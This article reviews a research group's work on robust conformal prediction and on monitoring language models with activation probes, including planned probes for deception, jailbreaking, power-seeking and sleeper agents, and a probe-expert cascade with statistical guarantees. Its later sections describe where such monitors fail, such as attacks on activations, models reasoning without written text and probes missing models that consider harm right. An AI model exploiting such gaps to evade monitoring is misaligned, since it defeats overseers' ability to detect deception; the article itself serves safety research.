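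VRCP's most serious limitation is that it scales poorly to large networks. Bounding the outputs took about half a second per image for the CIFAR10 network and 7.2 seconds for the larger CIFAR100 network. For TinyImageNet, Jeary and colleagues switched to a faster verifier with looser bounds. They accept that for large networks, exact verification is infeasible and faster verifiers give bounds too loose to be useful. They point out that VRCP works with any verifier, so it will benefit directly from any progress in verification, but this leaves it dependent on advances that others have yet to make.

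One alternative is to change the network instead of waiting for better verifiers. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, train networks whose output can't move further than their input does. If an attacker moves the input by ε, the output moves by at most ε, and the score changes by at most a known multiple of that. The lower bound on the score then requires only a subtraction:

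lower bound = S(x, y) − L · ε

where L is the multiple. Computing a robust set takes hardly longer than computing a plain one.

Massena and colleagues could not run VRCP on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, because verification scales poorly. Their method returned 111 labels on average, covered 97.4% of the images and took 0.012 seconds per image. The best competing smoothing method returned all 1,000 labels and took nearly eight seconds. On the three smaller collections, Massena and colleagues' method also returned smaller sets than VRCP.

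They also offer a way to avoid choosing ε in advance. A user can keep the plain prediction sets instead of enlarging them, and compute how far their coverage could fall under attack. The resulting bounds hold for all attack sizes at once, with a probability the user chooses. This suits someone who needs small sets and can tolerate a known loss of coverage.

However, the method protects only against attacks measured in the ℓ2 norm, and it needs a network built to stay within the limit, whereas VRCP can work with existing networks and other norms. Massena and colleagues also note that deep networks generally have a finite limit of this kind, but those based on attention, the design behind large language models, do not. So their work makes robust sets practical for large image classifiers if the developer plans for it before training.

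### Untried policies and counterfactual explanations

Exchangeability can also fail without an attacker. Kuipers, Kazemi and Paoletti worked with Rahul Mangharam's group at the University of Pennsylvania on predicting what happens when a robot or vehicle switches to a new policy, meaning a new rule for choosing actions, using only data recorded under the old one. Trying the new policy first may be too dangerous. The correction for changed conditions needs the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each trajectory, which normally depends on unknown physics and on how others react. Kuipers and colleagues include the agent's own actions in the trajectory, so the unknown parts cancel and leave only the two policies, which are known:

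w = product of new action probabilities / product of old action probabilities

This ratio differs for every possible future, and there are too many futures to check one by one. They therefore use the largest ratio they can find with a learned simulator, and get one region for all the agents together. If the search misses the true maximum, the region may be too small. In a simulated three-car race with a 95% target, the plain method's coverage fell to 93.0% under the largest policy change, while the new method's was 95.5%. In a game with three cooperating agents, the new method lost some coverage when the policy changed a lot, though far less than the plain method. Up to 6.6% of its regions in that game were infinite.

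Searching for explanations also breaks exchangeability. A counterfactual explanation tells someone the smallest change that would have altered a decision, such as how much more income would have won approval for a loan. The nearest such point often lies where the model is unsure, so following the advice may not work. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) accepts only points whose prediction set contains only the desired answer. But the optimiser that searches for these points may pick one unlike any real applicant, for which ordinary calibration guarantees little. CONFEX therefore divides the input space into small boxes, calibrates each separately and rejects points too far from the data in their box. The guarantee is still an average within each box, so it is only approximate for the point that the search selects. On Californian housing data, CONFEX raised a plausibility score,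 which measures resemblance to real data, from 0.36 with ordinary calibration to 0.72, but the suggested changes were seven times as large. Like VRCP, CONFEX requires exact reasoning about the whole model, and Bilkhoo and colleagues expect it to scale poorly to very large models.

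## What does he say about the safety of language models, and what has his group shown?

In October 2025 Paoletti presented monitoring language models as a precondition for regulating them. He asked in King's College London's *Project to verify AI models with confidence awarded major grant* (2025) how policymakers can confidently legislate on models manipulating or deceiving people if nobody can reliably detect it. The £300,000 grant went to him and Osvaldo Simeone, an engineering professor now at Northeastern University London.

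His argument applies most directly to laws that prohibit a behaviour. A regulator can require companies to test their models or report incidents without a detector for deception. But a test with an unknown error rate is weak evidence whether the model passes or fails, so even these requirements depend partly on better measurement.

He had made a related argument about machines two years earlier. In *How to ensure safety of learning-enabled cyber-physical systems?* (2023), Paoletti and Jim Woodcock, a computer scientist at the University of York, put an open question to the readers of a new journal. They pointed out that traditional verification works on models whose rules engineers have written down, and generally can't deal with components that learn from data. They argued that engineers must solve this before using such systems where safety is critical. They invited work on several approaches,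 including reasoning about a model's uncertainty and coping with changes, possibly hostile ones, while a system runs.

The article is a two-page call for research, and its examples are robots, aircraft, healthcare and cars. Language models were deployed first, and by 2025, when millions of people were using them, Paoletti was proposing to monitor them as they ran. He doesn't give a view on extinction risk, a pause in AI development or timelines in either text or in his Oxford talk that November.

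### Reading activations instead of text

A common way to check a language model is to have a second model evaluate its output. Detecting deceptive or harmful text is difficult, so the second model also has to be large and complex, which makes its judgments hard to explain.

A latent probe works on the first model's internal activations instead. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. The probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum:

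score = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. A score near 1 might mean "probably deceptive".

A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the language model has to compute anyway, whereas a second model must process the whole text again, often with billions of parameters. A probe can also give an earlier warning. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) found that activations from the prompt alone can sometimes be used to predict how a model will behave over its entire answer, before it has produced any of it.

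Text is also becoming less dependable evidence. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey concludes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

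Paoletti describes his approach as looking at the "inner reasoning of AI". This overstates what probes detect. Training a probe finds whatever pattern best separates the labelled examples, and that pattern, such as a topic or tone of voice, may only accompany deception in those examples. Probes may also miss a model that treats its harmful conduct as right. Haralambiev (2026) found this with small models on one artificial task in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*.

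### Verifiably robust conformal probes

Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, paid for the project. The project aims to give latent probes two guarantees, one on their ordinary errors and one that holds under attack. King's College London (2026) lists deception, harmfulness, jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and power-seeking among the intentions the probes should detect. The planned tests also include "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears.

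An ordinary probe gives a single score. If it rates an answer 0.4 for deception, a developer can't tell whether the true value might be 0.8. A conformal probe would give a range, say from 0.2 to 0.5, that contains the true score with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A developer with a limit of 0.6 could let an answer through if its whole range is below the limit, block it if the whole range is above, and inspect it more closely if the range includes the limit.

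Ashok and May had already used conformal prediction to bound the errors of probes. Paoletti and Simeone want to add robustness, using VRCP. VRCP's verifier scales poorly to large networks such as language models, but here it has to handle only the probe. In his Oxford slides, Paoletti proposes probes that are linear or small neural networks, and defines the attack as a change to the activations.

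For a linear probe, the worst case takes one line of algebra. If an attacker can shift the activations by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm, the weighted sum must stay between

w · z + b − ε‖w‖ and w · z + b + ε‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the weights. Suppose the sum is 0.4, ‖w‖ is 2 and ε is 0.1. No permitted attack can then move the sum outside the range from 0.2 to 0.6. The bound is exact and costs almost nothing to compute.

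Choosing ε is difficult because users type words and don't set activations directly. Even a small edit to a prompt might shift the activations by more than ε, and proving that it can't would require bounds on the language model itself, which brings back the scaling problem. Such a proof looks harder still because, as Massena and colleagues observe, attention-based networks generally have no finite limit on how far their output can move. Paoletti notes in the slides that defences built on activations have also worked against several kinds of attack on the input. This is encouraging, but it is an experimental finding that the mathematical guarantee would not cover.

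The guarantee also depends on how accurate the labels are. No instrument measures deception, so the "true" score is one that people or another model assigned. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a range that contains the label 90% of the time may contain the truth only 85% of the time. Deception is especially hard to label because it depends on what the model was trying to do. Researchers often avoid this problem by instructing a model to deceive, but the resulting examples may differ from deception that occurs without instruction. Because coverage is an average over all cases, the ranges could still miss the true score in most cases of deception if deception is rare.

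Results may take some time. Paoletti described the project in November 2025 as "still early stages". King's College London (2025) had advertised a research post on it the month before, and was advertising one again in March 2026, with a contract running to the end of October 2027. As of December 2026, no paper on robust conformal probes appears to have come out.

### When should a probe ask a larger model?

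In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), Pona, Paoletti and colleagues, including Yali Du and David Watson of King's, studied what an AI agent would have done in different circumstances. Changing an agent's output token by token can give meaningless answers, because the same word may stand for different actions in different contexts, so they reason about high-level features of the action.

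The following year, the same researchers, now with Simeone and Hosseini, turned to monitoring. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) accept that a probe that uses little compute will make mistakes, and ask when a second opinion is worth the extra compute. Simeone's involvement suggests a link with the Open Philanthropy project, but the researchers don't name a funder in the paper.

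Their system is a cascade in which a safety probe scores every input and some inputs also go to an "expert", a larger model that reads the text. McKenzie and colleagues had built a cascade of this kind in 2025. Theirs collected inputs into a batch and sent the expert a fixed share, the inputs for which the probe's scores were least certain. So it couldn't route each input as it arrived, and it sent the full share whether or not the expert helped.

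Uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to where the expert is useful. The expert may be wrong on the same inputs as the probe, and the probe may be confidently wrong on others. Pona and colleagues instead define the delegation value of an input x with the correct label y:

v(x, y) = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x)

This is the probability the expert gives to the correct label minus the probability the probe gives to it. A positive value means the expert scored better.

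Two of their examples show the difference. In the first, a medical assistant received a routine report on a wrist scan. The probe correctly treated it as low-stakes, giving it a 5% chance of being high-stakes, but the expert was almost certain it was high-stakes. The delegation value was −0.95, yet the uncertainty rule sent the input to the expert. In the second, a user asked a chatbot how to damage someone's car. The probe confidently labelled this low-stakes, while the expert correctly labelled it high-stakes, so the delegation value was +1.00. The uncertainty rule ranked the input 100th out of 128 and left the probe's mistake uncorrected.

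A running system can't compute this value, because it lacks the correct label and gets the expert's answer only after consulting the expert. Pona and colleagues therefore train a second probe to predict the value from the same activations. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the expert's score replaces the safety probe's.

The choice of threshold is what carries the guarantee. The user sets a limit, either on the share of inputs that go to the expert or on the error rate, and the method then works as follows:

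1. Take 100 candidate thresholds and estimate the cost and performance of each on one set of labelled examples. Discard any threshold that another one beats on both counts.
2. Test the remaining thresholds in turn on a separate set of examples. A threshold passes only if the results would be unlikely, at a chosen level such as 10%, for a system that in truth exceeded the limit.
3. Stop at the first threshold that fails.
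4. From those that passed, choose the one that does best on the other measure: performance if the limit was on cost, cost if the limit was on errors.

Statisticians call this procedure Learn-then-Test. It guarantees, with 90% confidence, that the particular threshold the user receives will stay within the limit on average over future inputs. Conformal prediction offers a slightly different guarantee, because its coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as inputs.

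### What the experiments found

The team tested the cascade on four datasets: conversations about online harm, clinical notes, doctor-patient dialogues, and exchanges in which a model uses software tools. The task was to tell high-stakes inputs from low-stakes ones. Stakes are easier to label than deception, and success on this task does not show that the method would catch a deceptive model.

Both probes used activations from a small model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The safety probe learned from 8,000 queries that another AI model had written. The main expert was Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. The team measured accuracy and AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. On its own, the safety probe had an accuracy of 72.8% and an AUROC of 84.8%.

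With up to 35% of inputs going to the expert, Calibrate-Then-Delegate beat McKenzie and colleagues' method by 4.0 AUROC points and 2.8 accuracy points. The gains were still 3.8 and 2.8 points when the team used a fixed quota but chose inputs by their predicted delegation value. McKenzie and colleagues average the probe's score with the expert's, whereas Calibrate-Then-Delegate replaces the probe's score with the expert's. When the team had both methods combine scores the same way, choosing by delegation value still did better when a low to moderate share of inputs went to the expert. The predicted values were imprecise, with a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the true values, but they still worked better than uncertainty for choosing inputs.

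The advantage in accuracy was larger with a poor expert. The team used the 1-billion-parameter Llama model itself as the expert, and it did worse than the probe on average in all four datasets. At the same budget, the new method was ahead by 4.4 AUROC points and 6.6 accuracy points. It also stopped consulting the expert when doing so no longer helped. When allowed to send 80% of inputs, it sent about 35%, while the fixed-quota method sent the full 80%.

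Pona and colleagues then reversed the problem. They required an accuracy of at least 80%, with 90% confidence, and let the method minimise the number of calls to the large expert. They compared this method with a naive one that accepted any threshold whose observed error was at most 20%, and repeated the experiment with 500 random splits of the data.

| | Calibrate-Then-Delegate | Naive selection |
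|---|---|---|
| Trials that missed the accuracy target | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Trials that produced a usable threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share of inputs sent to the expert | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The naive method fails so often because a threshold that just meets the target on a few hundred examples has a good chance of having a true error rate slightly above it. The statistical test adds a safety margin. With about 555 test examples, a 20% error rate would mean 111 mistakes, but a threshold passes only with 98 or fewer. As a result, the system calls the expert more than twice as often, and in a third of the trials no usable threshold is found.

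Those empty trials also make the failure rate look lower than it is for someone who receives a threshold. The 5.6% is a share of all 500 trials, but among the trials that produced a threshold, about 8.5% missed the target. In a harder test, with the weak expert and a simpler probe, the method produced a threshold in only 18.4% of trials. Pona and colleagues report failure rates between 4.2% and 6.4% of all trials across the probe designs. If that range includes this test, more than a fifth of the thresholds it produced missed the target. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which counts a trial without a threshold as a success, but a developer who sees only the final threshold could easily misread the guarantee.

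An accuracy target has the same weakness as average coverage. If high-stakes inputs are rare, a monitor could miss all of them and still meet the target. The experiments avoided this problem because the four datasets contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes inputs. Users of the method can choose another measure of error, such as the share of high-stakes inputs the monitor misses, but certifying that this share is low would require many labelled high-stakes examples.

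Both guarantees assume that the calibration examples and future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. A change in what users ask can break this assumption, and an attacker who picks inputs to mislead the monitor does break it. Robust probes might eventually fill this gap, but a guarantee for the whole cascade would have to cover both the safety probe and the second probe, because the decision to call the expert depends on the second probe, which uses the same activations.
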